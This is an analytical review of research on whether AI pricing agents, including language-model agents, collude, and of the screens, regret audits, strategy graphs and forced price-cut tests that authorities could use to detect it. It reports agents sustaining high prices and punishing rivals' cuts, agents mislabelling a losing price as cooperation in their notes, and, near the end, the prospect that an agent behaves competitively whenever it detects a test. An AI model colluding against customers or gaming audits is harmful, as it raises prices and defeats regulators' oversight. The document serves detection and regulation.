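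Rents are even harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues note that the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software to landlords, targeted information-sharing that could help competitors coordinate. If rents rise after landlords adopt such software, it may be helping each landlord respond to demand or helping them set rents jointly. Even evidence of joint pricing would not show whether independent agents would learn to collude, because landlords who use the same software share a supplier.

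Neither the German study nor the Amazon study isolates agents based on language models. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and others which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But a firm can raise its markup without colluding, by working out what each customer will pay.

### Does punishment hold the prices up?

If language-model agents collude in Harrington's sense, they should respond to a rival's price cut strongly enough to make it unprofitable. Fish and colleagues estimated their agents' responses in ordinary play after the first 100 rounds. With the profitability prompt, a rival's price cut of 10 cents led an agent to charge about 1 cent less in the next round. If the rival's cut lasted, the agent's reduction would grow to about 2 cents. With the other prompt, the agent's reduction in the next round was only 0.2 cents.

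Fish and colleagues reasonably call these responses consistent with reward and punishment, since they go in the right direction and were stronger under the prompt that produced higher prices. But they look too weak to deter a firm from cutting its price. Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and earn 32.7 per round. If one permanently cuts its price to 1.70 and the other comes down to 1.78, the first firm earns 34.5 per round, so the cut is profitable. However, the estimate averages over many small price changes, and a large, sudden cut might provoke a much stronger response. To find out, researchers have to force such a cut, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning agents.

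Inertia seems to explain the high prices in Lee's most collusive markets. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents cut their prices about half the time when a rival newly undercut them. Later they did so only about one time in five, and they usually left their prices unchanged. DeepSeek agents benefited: in markets they shared with Gemini, they charged 1.79 while Gemini charged 1.85, and they earned considerably more for the rest of the run. A threat of punishment cannot explain why Gemini kept its price that high, since its rivals were already undercutting it.

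Some of the high prices were mistakes. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all four agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half of the Nash profit. By the demand formula, any one of them could have earned about 14 times as much by cutting its price to 2.00. Yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, which is a reason to be cautious about the many notes in these experiments that mention avoiding price wars.

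Several kinds of algorithm, and many language models under a wide range of prompts, have set prices above the competitive level. Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations probably have too. Researchers still disagree about how often punishment sustains these prices. Outside Q-learning, agents that stop adjusting too early would explain much of the evidence at least as well as collusion would.

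## Can screens find collusion among AI pricing agents?

Screening looks well suited to pricing agents because it requires neither a confession nor proof that firms communicated. But the usual markers of collusion come from cartels run by people, who had to meet, bargain over price changes and check whether anyone was cheating. Software avoids most of that work, so agents could collude without producing those markers. Software also gives firms that aren't colluding new reasons to price alike, so a screen may flag them merely for using similar programs.

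### Steady prices and parallel prices

Agents that collude tacitly do not have to negotiate each price change, as the members of a cartel do. They can adjust their prices every hour as costs and demand change, and a variance screen could then miss them.

By contrast, agents that compete can set very steady prices. A fixed rule keeps the price the same until something triggers a change. A Q-learning agent's prices become regular once it stops experimenting, whether they end up near the competitive level or far above it.

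Lee's four-firm simulations allow a rough estimate of a screen's accuracy. Suppose a screen flags every market whose prices settled. In the four line-ups with a collusion index above 0.7, prices settled in 72 of 80 runs, a hit rate of 90 per cent. In the other seven, they settled in 41 of 140, a false-alarm rate of 29 per cent if we count all seven as competitive. At those rates, if 5 per cent of real markets were collusive, only about one flag in seven would be correct. Even this may overstate the screen's accuracy, because the steady high prices in those simulations seem to have come largely from inertia, so the screen would mostly be detecting agents that had stopped adjusting.

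Parallel prices are at least as ambiguous. Firms usually don't announce that they use pricing software, so an investigator may have to detect it first, as Nazzini and Henderson (2024) explain in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"*. The survey of Amazon sellers mentioned in the first section detected it by looking for prices that changed often and closely followed another seller's price. Prices that closely follow a competitor's would count as a sign of collusion in a classic screen.

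The software on sale makes such parallels likely. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) catalogues 185 repricing tools from 130 firms, some costing only a few dozen euros a month. One tool lets a seller stay €5 above its cheapest competitor, subject to a minimum margin. If the only two sellers of a product both used that rule, each would keep moving €5 above the other until the price reached a ceiling. A screen for sudden rises in margins would flag both sellers, although neither would gain from keeping the rule.

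Colluding firms might also disguise parallel prices. The French and German competition authorities have suggested that firms could program their software to charge different prices occasionally. Firms in Alberta's wholesale electricity market may have done something similar. In 2013 the market monitor suspected that they were marking their anonymous bids so that competitors could recognise them. A machine-learning program could identify the bidder 86 per cent of the time. After the monitor published its concerns, the obvious patterns in the decimals of the bids disappeared and the program's accuracy fell, but within three months its accuracy had returned to 82 per cent. Disguise may therefore defeat a simple screen without removing all the information in the bids.

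### Breaks, price wars and cycles

The frozen-perch cartel's collapse showed up as a sudden change in prices. Collusion among AI pricing agents may never produce such a change. Calzolari and Hanspach note that suppliers often train self-learning tools partly in simulated markets. If an agent learned to collude there, it would collude from its first day in the real market, and its record would contain no competitive period for comparison.

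The firm's older prices might still differ from those the agent charges. But a break in prices on the day a firm installs software could simply mean that the software estimates demand better than the manager did. A break can therefore show when a firm adopted software, as it did in the German petrol study, without showing that the firm colluded.

A short price war followed by a return to high prices is another classic sign of collusion, since it may mean that cartel members punished one that cheated and then resumed colluding. The Q-learning agents responded in much this way when researchers forced one of them to cut its price. But simple pricing rules produce the same pattern. Many sellers program their software to undercut rivals until the price gets too low, then raise it sharply. One product has a "sleep mode" that ends price wars by raising prices to a set maximum overnight, when few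 people are buying.

The timing of the price jump may help distinguish between the explanations. In one long-known form of tacit collusion, firms take turns undercutting each other until the price reaches cost, then each waits for another to raise it first. Nazzini and Henderson recount that in the Amazon data Musolff studied, prices usually jumped well before they reached cost, at a preset level or hour and with no waiting. That looks more like a rule than a response to a rival, although a rule can also be collusive.

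Wieting and Sapi also looked for these patterns on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, in *Algorithms in the Marketplace* (2021). They collected more than two months of prices for about 2,800 popular products and found five patterns associated with repricing software, but could not establish that any came from collusion. They were most suspicious of prices that shot up and then drifted down, because costs were unlikely to have changed so quickly. They saw this pattern 11 per cent of the time. Their later work with Hanspach showed that simple pricing rules can generate typical algorithmic patterns, so this pattern is weaker evidence of collusion than it first appeared.

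Wieting and Sapi also saw prices jump or drop very briefly and then return. The Amazon survey had attributed similar blips to faults in Amazon's systems. They disagreed, partly because other sellers sometimes reacted to the blips, and speculated that a brief drop might warn rivals that a seller could punish them. Nobody has shown which explanation is right.

Collusion among agents might produce fewer price wars than a human cartel. A cartel member whose sales fall may not know whether a partner has cheated or demand has fallen, and may start a price war by mistake. Better data make such mistakes less likely. But in a model by Miklós-Thal and Tucker, accurate forecasts also make it more tempting to undercut partners when demand is about to rise. Investigators therefore can't learn much from theory about how many price wars to expect.

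### Demand, and the assumption that honest firms optimise

Some cartels lower their prices when demand is high, because members would gain most from cheating then. Rent-setting software seems to do the opposite. Calder-Wang and Kim found that apartment buildings using the software charged more than others in booms and less in busts. They also found that wider use of the software could raise rents throughout a market, including in buildings without it. A screen for low prices in booms would have missed this effect, whatever its cause.

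Tests designed for auctions have a different problem. The narrow-margin test described earlier assumes that an honest firm that keeps losing narrowly will lower its bid. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020) criticises econometric tests that assume equilibrium behaviour because they flag too many innocent firms. This criticism is more serious for pricing agents, because some of the language-model agents in the previous section left their prices unchanged while rivals undercut them. An agent that bid as passively could fail the narrow-margin test without colluding with anyone.

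### What better data can add

Investigators studying software may have far more data than those who studied road builders. On Bol.com, Wieting and Sapi recorded 28 price changes per product per day when they checked prices every two hours. In a second round, when they checked fewer products about every half hour, they recorded 292. The products and dates differed, but the gap suggests that the slower checks missed most of the changes. Musolff had a nearly complete set of notifications from one repricing company, covering 1.3 billion price changes over 577 days.

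Investigators can use records this detailed to see which seller moved first and how quickly the others responded. They may also find evidence of how rivals respond to a price cut, which a stable human cartel seldom leaves. Some repricing tools try different prices to learn how customers and rivals react, and each trial cut gives investigators a chance to see what rivals do.

Screens have limits even when price data are frequent. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) point out in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* that a price history shows only one path through an agent's strategy, and that a response to a rival can be hard to tell from a response to demand.

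Exact adoption dates would help too, and a supplier or platform could look them up. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington, 2024) proposes a test that uses such dates. Competitors' average price should rise with the share of firms using one supplier's software if they agreed to adopt it, but not if each firm decided alone.

The second prediction is surprising, but it follows because a firm deciding alone pays only for the advantage that the software gives it over firms without it. High prices among users also help the firms without it, so they don't add to that advantage, and the supplier can't charge more for software that keeps prices high.

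In small German markets, petrol stations' margins rose only when every station had adopted pricing software, which is roughly the pattern that would indicate an agreement under this test. But programs that had learned to collude tacitly would produce the same pattern even if each station had bought its software independently. The test works best when we already know that the supplier designed the pricing rule and that the programs did not learn it from each other.

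### Nobody knows the error rates

No published study appears to have run the classic screens on both colluding and competing agents and counted the hits and false alarms. This would be fairly easy in simulations, where researchers can check for collusion by cutting one agent's price and seeing whether its rival punishes the cut. Real markets offer no comparable check, because no firm has been convicted over agents that learned to collude by themselves. A screen trained on simulated agents might also lose accuracy in a real market, much as the Swiss model did in Japan.

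Researchers have proposed new tests instead. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) asked how two firms would set up their Q-learning agents if each sought only to maximize its own profit. They simulated a million pairs of settings. In the one pair where neither firm could gain by changing its settings, the agents kept trying random prices more than a quarter of the time, and average profit was only slightly above the competitive level. The researchers therefore propose treating noisy, similar and low prices as consistent with competition, and steady prices as a sign that the firms coordinated their settings.

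This test has the same weakness as a variance screen because both treat steadiness as suspicious. A fixed pricing rule never experiments, so the test would reject it even if it charged a competitive price. Few real shops would let software choose more than a quarter of their prices at random. Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge that two competing Q-learning agents are unlikely in a real market, and they report no error rates.

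An, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Detecting Algorithmic Collusion by Algorithms*, let the authority learn as well as the firms. Two simulated firms chose how much to produce, and the authority, a third Q-learning agent, decided when to audit them. Without the authority, the firms produced 18 per cent less than the competitive quantity when their costs were fixed and 5 per cent less when their costs varied at random. Adding the authority raised output to the competitive level or higher, but when the firms' costs varied, this happened only if the authority's reward for catching colluders was at least about twice the cost of an audit.

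These results show that audits can discipline learning agents, but the simulated authority had advantages that a real one lacks. It could calculate the competitive quantity and punish firms for producing too little, without proof of an agreement.

### Bidders that share a model

Two firms may unknowingly buy agents built on the same language model. If the model leads both agents to bid high or low in the same rounds, the seller loses money, because the highest bid tends to be lower when bids move together. Correlated bids are also a standard sign of a cartel.

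In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this happens by default. They gave each of 20 language models from 19 developers three different prompts, and had the resulting 60 agents bid for the same simulated orders over 200 rounds. They then predicted every bid from the order's features, such as its size and urgency, and compared the parts of the bids that the features could not explain.

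The unexplained parts had an average correlation of 0.053 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) between two agents built on the same model. The correlation was 0.0001 between agents built on different models. The averages by developer ranged from −0.05 to 0.17, so sharing a model does not always make agents bid alike.

The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are.

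| Temperature | Correlation, allowing for two order features | Correlation, allowing for all six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.147 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.110 | 0.053 |
| 0.6 | 0.066 | 0.009 |
| 1.0 | 0.028 | −0.008 |
| 1.4 | 0.028 | −0.004 |

After accounting for all six features, only the figure at 0.3 is clearly different from zero. The downward trend is better supported, and Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could consider requiring a higher temperature. The first column shows that an auditor who overlooks some of the information bidders share will mistake an ordinary response to it for a link between the bidders.

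A correlation of 0.053 is also very small. With a single pair of bidders, an auditor would need about 1,400 rounds to have an even chance of distinguishing it from zero at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the pair bid once an hour, that would take about two months.

Xu and colleagues also prove that a test that uses only one firm's prices or bids cannot detect every profitable form of coordination, however much data is available. Comparing firms with each other avoids that limit, but then the investigator must know how similar honest competitors normally are.

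### When honest bidders already move together

To find out, Xu and colleagues studied Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network where firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added next. The bids are public and each builder keeps the same identity over time, though builders do not use language models to bid. The data cover 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days.

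An authority willing to flag 5 per cent of honest pairs by mistake must set its threshold at the correlation that only 5 per cent of honest pairs exceed. On Ethereum this threshold was 0.81 after the researchers removed pairs they knew belonged to one operator. It fell to 0.50 after they also removed pairs whose bids arrived at almost the same moments, which may share equipment. Even 0.50 is more than nine times the correlation between language-model agents that share a model, so a screen using either threshold would almost never flag them.

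More data barely lower the threshold. When the researchers used about thirty times as many rounds for the same 55 pairs, the correlation that chance alone could produce fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the level that the top 5 per cent of pairs exceeded fell only from 0.910 to 0.893. These builders do bid alike, so a longer record only measures their similarity more precisely. Removing the five strongest movements common to all the bids did not lower the threshold much either.

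The threshold is also uncertain. Nobody has confirmed that the remaining pairs are honest, and if some of them collude, 0.81 is too high. If some of the pairs with similar timing are genuine competitors, 0.50 is too low. Honest firms may also be much less correlated in other markets. An authority therefore has to measure how similar honest firms are in the market it is screening, rather than take a threshold from theory or another market. This is difficult when it does not know which firms are honest.

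### Counting independent bidders

On Ethereum, the five pairs of bidders that a screen for collusion would have flagged first each belonged to a single operator, which may lawfully bid under several names. Bids within these pairs had correlations of up to 0.992, and the two bidders in a pair almost never overtook each other.

Xu and colleagues therefore propose using the same statistic to help estimate how many independent decision-makers a market contains, even though it may not reveal whether two bidders are conspiring. With a threshold of 0.80, it flagged 95.8 per cent of the 24 pairs known to share an operator and 5.4 per cent of the rest. Those 24 pairs came from only six operators, so performance elsewhere could be much worse. If the same rates held for all 780 possible pairs among 40 bidders, the screen would flag 23 pairs that share an operator and about 41 others.

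Counting operators instead of identities can considerably change how concentrated a market appears. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' shares. On one day of data, with shares based on how often each bidder held the top bid, the index was 0.066 for 40 separate identities and 0.228 after the researchers grouped them into 23 known operators. The first figure is equivalent to a market with about 15 equal competitors, and the second to one with between four and five.

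This is useful for a structural screen, but less useful for agents that share a language model. Their bids are so weakly correlated that the statistic would count them as independent. An authority would therefore have to ask each firm which model it uses. Even a correct count of independent agents would not rule out collusion, because agents that decide separately can still learn to collude.

### What authorities say they are doing

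In March 2026, Britain's CMA said that it was "actively screening for algorithmic collusion". It uses machine learning and AI agents alongside older methods, and treats the results as one part of the evidence. It did not explain which markers it looks for or report any cases the screening had uncovered.

The CMA had earlier built a tool that searches online prices for signs that a manufacturer is dictating what shops charge. Colombia's authority uses bots that pose as customers to collect prices from online shops. Nazzini and Henderson note that most such systems collect prices at most once a day, which is far too rarely to follow sellers that change prices every few minutes.

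Other authorities use algorithms mainly to look for human cartels. Turkey's competition authority plans to scan public tenders more closely with its own algorithms and statistical models, according to *Kamu ihalelerinde rekabet denetimi algoritma ile buluşuyor* (Karakuş, 2026). The US Justice Department has told companies to find out what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). Those facts would help an investigator distinguish pricing based on shared data from independent pricing, but they are seldom visible in the prices. The CMA says it has also built the expertise to investigate pricing systems directly.

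## What can an authority learn by testing the algorithm itself?

An authority may be able to run a firm's pricing algorithm to see how it would have responded to a price cut that no rival made, which market data do not show. An algorithm audit examines a pricing algorithm's records or responses, not just market prices.

Reading an algorithm's source code takes experts a long time, and firms fear it will expose their trade secrets. If the algorithm is a neural network, experts can learn little from its code about the prices it will set. Researchers have therefore designed audits that don't require the source code. The least intrusive uses only a seller's own records. Others need the software's answers to a list of test questions, or a working copy of the whole market.

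### Profit passed up

A colluding firm could earn more in the current round by undercutting its rivals, but holds back. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose measuring the profit it gives up. Their measure, calibrated regret, compares what a seller earned with what it would have earned by systematically replacing each price it used with a better one:

calibrated regret = average profit with the best replacements − average profit earned.

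Suppose a product costs 5 to make. The seller charges 10, sells 4 units per round and earns 20. At a price of 8 it would have sold 9 units and earned 27, so its regret is 7 per round. If it charged 10 in only half of the rounds and the best possible price in the rest, its regret would average 3.5 per round.

In the standard test market, two firms at the Nash price by definition have no regret. Two firms at the monopoly price each earn 33.7 per round. Either could have earned about 41.2 by charging 1.66, so each has a regret of about 7.4.

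Learning takes time, so the audit allows some regret at the start but requires a seller's average regret to shrink towards zero as the rounds accumulate. A seller can achieve this whatever its rivals do.

The measure also lets sellers use what they know about demand. Two hotels may both charge more on weekdays, when business travellers arrive. A screen for parallel prices might flag them, but their regret is zero if each price is the best one for its day.

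A simpler measure compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass that test. Their seller can recognise customers who won't pay much and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its only rival. Under the example's demand assumptions, it earns about 0.178 per customer, while no single price would have earned more than 0.177. Calibrated regret still exposes the seller, because the seller would have earned about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 every time it charged 0.66.

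### From a log to a verdict

In each round, the seller's software logs the probability it gave to every possible price, the price it then charged, and the quantity it sold. The authority does not need to see rivals' prices.

The audit does need to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. Suppose the software charges 8 in one round out of ten, and the seller sells 9 units each time. The audit divides those 9 units by 0.1 to get 90, and counts zero for every round with a different price. The average across all rounds is then 9, the correct number of units for a price of 8. This works because the software chose at random when to charge 8.

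The authority rarely knows the seller's cost, so it tries every cost in a plausible range and uses the one that makes the seller look best, which can change the verdict. In the first example, the regret disappears at any cost above 6.4. At a cost of 7, the seller earns 12 at a price of 10 and would have earned only 9 at a price of 8. In the standard test market, where the true cost is 1, the monopoly price would look competitive to an authority that could not rule out a cost of 1.53.

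Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same weakness with learning agents. They simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The audit's estimate of the first seller's regret was about 0.012 using the true cost, but about 0.003 using a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail in the first case and pass in the second.

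An authority can narrow the range by investigating costs in the industry. It could also require pricing software to log the cost that each seller enters. Logging would be easiest for a platform or supplier that provides the same software to many sellers.

### How much data does the audit need?

The audit adds a margin for error to its estimate of regret, so a seller with too little data fails. Hartline and colleagues calculate how many rounds are enough for a reliable verdict:

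rounds = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest of them, r is the regret the authority will tolerate, π is the smallest probability the software gives to any price it uses, and α is the accepted chance of error. The formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds for ten prices with a maximum of 1, a tolerated regret of 0.05, a minimum probability of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of error. At one round per second, that would take more than 200 years.

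If the software used each price at least 5 per cent of the time, about nine years would be enough, but it would then choose half of its prices at random. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and an audit of real data might take much less time. Even so, Hartline and colleagues consider the audit suitable mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

The 2024 audit also required the software to have some chance of choosing each possible price in every round. Many sellers would object, if only because they prefer prices like 2.99 to 3.00. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the worst about prices that the seller never tries. If a seller charges 8 and 12 but never 10, the audit assumes that the seller would have sold as much at 10 as at 8. If the seller never charges less than 8, the audit assumes that every customer would have bought at 7.

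A seller therefore can't pass by leaving gaps in its record. But a seller with one fixed price would usually fail, even if that price was competitive, because its record has no evidence about other prices.

Sellers can also fail the audit because their software is bad at setting prices. The Q-learning sellers in the 2025 simulation did not remember their rival's prices, so they could not have punished a price cut. Their high prices came from inaccurate estimates of profit. Hartline and colleagues accept that the audit fails such sellers, because good algorithms are easy to obtain and a firm has no sound business reason to use a bad one.

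A harder objection is that a firm also fails the audit if it keeps its price high because it expects rivals to match any cut. Present law generally allows this, and a duty to keep calibrated regret low is close to the kind of order that Judge Breyer thought unworkable. Firms can at least comply with this duty, since algorithms that satisfy it already exist. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends such a duty, partly because an authority can check compliance from data without seeing the source code.

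### High prices without threats

If all sellers have vanishing calibrated regret, economic theory predicts competitive prices. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove this for the standard test market and for a broader class of agents, which only have to learn to avoid any price that has almost always earned less than some other price.

The proof rules out high prices step by step. If neither firm charges more than 1.92, any price above 1.66 earns less than 1.66 would, whatever the rival does. Both agents therefore learn to stay at or below 1.66. Once they do, the same argument rules out prices above about 1.55, then those above about 1.51, and the process ends near the Nash price of 1.47.

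The simpler measure of regret gives no such protection. Nisan and Zerah prove that if customers must buy from one of the two sellers, some agents can do as well as the best single price and still reach arbitrarily high prices together.

Nisan and Zerah's result does not apply to Q-learning agents, because these agents take future profits into account. Such an agent may avoid a price cut that would raise its profit today because it has learned that lower profits follow. Nisan and Zerah expect sufficiently clever agents to do the same, so their result does not cover the agents that worry authorities most.

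It also matters that every seller has low calibrated regret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) found that when only one of two sellers does, prices can approach the monopoly level even though neither seller threatens the other.

Suppose a product costs nothing to make, customers will pay up to 1 for it, and they all buy from the cheaper of two sellers. Competition would push the price almost to zero. One seller uses an algorithm with vanishing regret. The other ignores its rival's prices and draws its own at random from between 0.37 and 1, so that for any p in that range, its price is at least p with probability 0.37/p. It therefore charges exactly 1 with a probability of 37 per cent.

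The algorithm now earns about p × 0.37/p = 0.37 at any price p in that range. A slight change in the odds makes the highest price the most profitable, so the algorithm learns to charge almost 1. Customers then pay 0.74 on average, and each seller earns 0.37.

The seller with random prices could earn more for a while by always charging just under 1. But the algorithm would then learn to undercut it, so neither firm has a lasting reason to change its software.

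Hartline and colleagues reply that the audit would catch this arrangement, because the seller with random prices has high calibrated regret. It earned 0.37 and could have earned almost 1. This answers the objection only if the authority audits every seller. If it audited only the seller using the algorithm, it would find nothing wrong, even though customers were paying close to the monopoly price.

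### Mapping the software's responses

An authority that can test the software directly needs to estimate less from past sales. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose freezing each firm's software so that it stops learning, then determining what price it would charge in every possible situation.

The answers form a strategy graph. Each point is a situation, such as the prices two firms charged last round, and an arrow leads from it to the prices they would charge next. Following the arrows from any starting point eventually leads to prices that repeat, which the researchers call an attractor.

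Researchers began with a version of the standard test market that has only three prices: the Nash price, the monopoly price and one halfway between. Two firms can therefore set nine combinations of prices. If the firms compete, they go straight from any combination to both charging the Nash price. In a typical case of collusion, the firms stay at the monopoly price once both charge it. After any departure, both charge the Nash price for one round and then return to the monopoly price.

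| Measure | Competing firms | Colluding firms |
|---|---|---|
| Attractor in-degree: situations that lead directly to the final prices | 9 | 2 |
| Maximum betweenness: situations whose path back includes the same intermediate situation | 1 | 8 |
| Average number of steps to the final prices | 0.89 | 1.67 |

The punishment shows up as a bottleneck that almost every path goes through. An authority can find it without knowing costs, demand, or even which prices are high.

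Eschenbaum and Meylahn then tested these measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents that each chose from 15 prices. The correlation with the collusion index was 0.67 for maximum betweenness, −0.67 for attractor in-degree and 0.57 for the average number of steps. A correlation of 0.67 means a measure accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in the index. The measures are therefore useful for choosing which firms to investigate, but too weak to decide a case.

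The measures provide little information about agents that place almost no value on future profit, because hardly any of those agents colluded. They work better for patient agents. Among the most patient pairs with an index above 0.8, the median pair had a bottleneck on the path back from 223 of 224 situations.

These measures miss collusion with permanent punishment. If one price cut leads to low prices forever, no path returns to the high price. The high price then sits in a small, separate part of the graph, while the large part that the researchers measure looks competitive. They classed 28 equilibria in the three-price market as competitive, but 27 of these contained a hidden scheme of this kind. Q-learning agents rarely learn such schemes, but a programmer could easily write one.

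The screen would also pass two agents that charged the monopoly price in every situation, since all the arrows would lead directly to that price. Such agents do not collude by Harrington's definition, but their customers would pay just as much as if they did.

The number of situations to test grows quickly with the number of firms and the length of their algorithms' memory. If two firms each choose among 15 prices and their algorithms remember one round, there are 225 situations to test for each algorithm. With a memory of three rounds, there are about 11.4 million. Language-model agents can draw on a far longer history and may respond differently each time to the same situation. An authority could test them only on a sample of situations, and might miss the ones that reveal punishment.

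### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

An authority that can copy a running market can test how the agents respond to a price cut without waiting for one to happen. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copy the market together with each agent's history, notes and upcoming random draws. They force an agent to cut its price for a single round in one copy and leave the other unchanged. Any later difference between the copies should come from the forced cut.

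For example, both agents may be charging 1.81 when the researchers force one agent's price down by 10 per cent, to 1.63, in one copy. If the other agent then charges 1.63 in that copy and 1.81 in the unchanged one, it has matched the full cut, so its response is 1.

Even a firm that cares only about its current profit would match part of the cut, because its best price falls when its rival's does. In this market, it would match between 29 and 44 per cent of the cut. A response therefore suggests punishment only if it is clearly larger than that. The researchers also check whether the firm that cut its price gained or lost over the following rounds.

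They use several controls to check the test itself:

- They run two copies without forcing anything. The agents' replies agreed 94 to 98 per cent of the time on the researchers' own servers, but only 23 to 45 per cent of the time through OpenAI's online service, where results are therefore less precise.
- They test agents that are known to punish. Q-learning agents responded to a cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the cheating agent lost money. Language models with instructions to punish also responded strongly.
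- They test agents with instructions to consider only the current round, which have no reason to punish.
- They express every price in a currency unit ten times smaller. This should not affect real collusion, but it will affect an agent that simply favours certain numbers.

A control test can expose a false positive. When a rival cut its price, the language model Qwen3-32B cut its own by more than a profit-maximising firm would, which looked like punishment. But it did the same when told to consider only the current round, so the larger cuts were not evidence of punishment.

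Of the nine language models that Tran and Yu prompted to set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished. Several of the others priced near or above the monopoly level, mostly by following habits regardless of the market. In six of seven tests with the researchers' own prompt, changing the currency unit changed where the agents' prices fell between the Nash and monopoly levels.

GPT-5.2 matched a 10 per cent price cut in full, whereas a firm maximising only its current profit would have matched 37 per cent of it. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and the results were too noisy to show whether the cut lost money. A large cut can therefore provoke a much stronger response than Fish and colleagues estimated from small price changes in ordinary play. Such estimates can also wrongly suggest punishment. When Tran and Yu told another model to consider only the current round,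 its prices still followed its rival's closely enough to produce the same apparent evidence.

In the clearest demonstration, researchers trained copies of a small language model by trial and error, some against a rival that always copied the agent's last price and others against a rival that often undercut it. They then paired each agent with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit.

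The two groups responded differently to a forced price cut. Agents from the first group did not respond, so the cut raised the cheating firm's profit. They had learned to avoid being punished but not to punish others. Agents from the second group matched the cut, and the cheating firm lost money, though this happened in only four of nine training runs. The punishment was also weak, since cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable.

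### Does it count as collusion if nobody punishes?

Harrington and Calvano et al. use "collusion" only for high prices that depend on reward and punishment. Arunachaleswaran et al. think the definition may need to include strategies without explicit threats.

The usual defence of the narrow definition is that high prices correct themselves when firms don't punish price cuts, because a firm loses money by keeping its price high. This fits the trained agents that ignored price cuts, because the first firm to try a lower price would profit.

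It does not fit the seller with random prices. That seller has no lasting reason to switch, because its rival's algorithm would gradually learn to undercut it. This ordinary learning acts as a punishment, although nobody designed it as one. A test that forces a price cut for one round would probably miss this, because such an algorithm hardly reacts to a single round.

It is therefore better to ask whether a firm could gain by charging less, once its rivals have had time to adapt, than whether the software contains a threat. If the firm could not gain, the high price will probably last, and an authority has good reason to intervene whether or not we call the conduct collusion. If it could, the authority may only need to make sure that firms notice the opportunity.

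Liability is a separate matter. It would be harsh to fine a firm for collusion because its software learned badly, but an authority could still order the firm to change the software. Britain's market investigations may already allow such an order.

Carissimo and colleagues would instead look for signs that firms coordinated their algorithms' settings. This places the blame on people rather than software, but two firms' settings could also look coordinated because both firms copied the same published example.

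### Access, cost and false alarms

| | Regret audit | Strategy graph | Forced price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority needs | Each seller's log and a range for its costs | Answers from every firm's frozen software | A copy of the market with all its agents |
| Main cost | Random prices and a very long record | Number of questions | Building a realistic copy |
| Innocent firms it may flag | Those with poor software or a fixed price | Those with odd responses in rare situations | Those that match rivals' prices out of habit |
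| Collusion it may miss | Prices that would be competitive at a higher cost | Permanent punishment | Punishment only for large or lasting cuts |

Nobody has measured how often any of these tests flags innocent firms in a real market. The strategy graph has no threshold yet, so an authority would have to decide how strong a bottleneck must be to count as suspicious.

The forced price cut gives the most direct evidence of punishment, and the computing is inexpensive. Tran and Yu spent about $245 on OpenAI's service for their whole study. The harder part is obtaining every firm's agent and simulating customers well enough for the agents to behave as they would in the real market. If an authority cannot copy the agents, it could compare price cuts in similar real markets, but the results would be less precise.

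Simulated tests also give firms a chance to cheat. Volkswagen's cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and a pricing agent could likewise behave competitively whenever it detected a test. Hartline and colleagues prefer records from the live market partly for this reason. With the other two tests, the authority must check that the firm uses the same software it submits.

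An authority can also run the tests in sequence. A regret audit could show which sellers are passing up profit, and a forced price cut could then show whether they do so because a rival would punish them.

### What can an authority demand?

Competition authorities can already use their general powers to obtain many of the records they need. Under the EU's Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can require firms to supply information, and during an inspection it can copy business records in any medium. The US Justice Department can demand documents, written answers and testimony before it brings a civil case. These powers should cover source code and pricing logs, since both are records.

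But a power to collect records helps only if the records exist, and a firm may never have stored the probabilities that the regret audit needs. It is also unclear whether these general powers oblige a firm to run its software on an authority's test questions.

Some newer laws give authorities broader powers. The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the Commission demand access to algorithms and data, along with explanations and information about testing. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA require a firm to perform a specified demonstration or test. These powers support special rules for the largest digital platforms, so they would not help much against two ordinary online shops whose pricing agents had learned to collude.

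Access alone would not make tacit collusion illegal either, even if an authority could prove that two agents punish each other's price cuts.

### Banning algorithms by what they do

Harrington proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties, whether or not the firms communicated. An authority can inspect the pricing rule itself by reading the code or by feeding the algorithm simulated data and watching the prices it sets.

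The law would need to specify which properties it forbids. Harrington suggests running learning algorithms in simulated markets until some collude and others compete, then looking for properties that only the colluding ones have. Bottlenecks in a strategy graph are one candidate for such a property.

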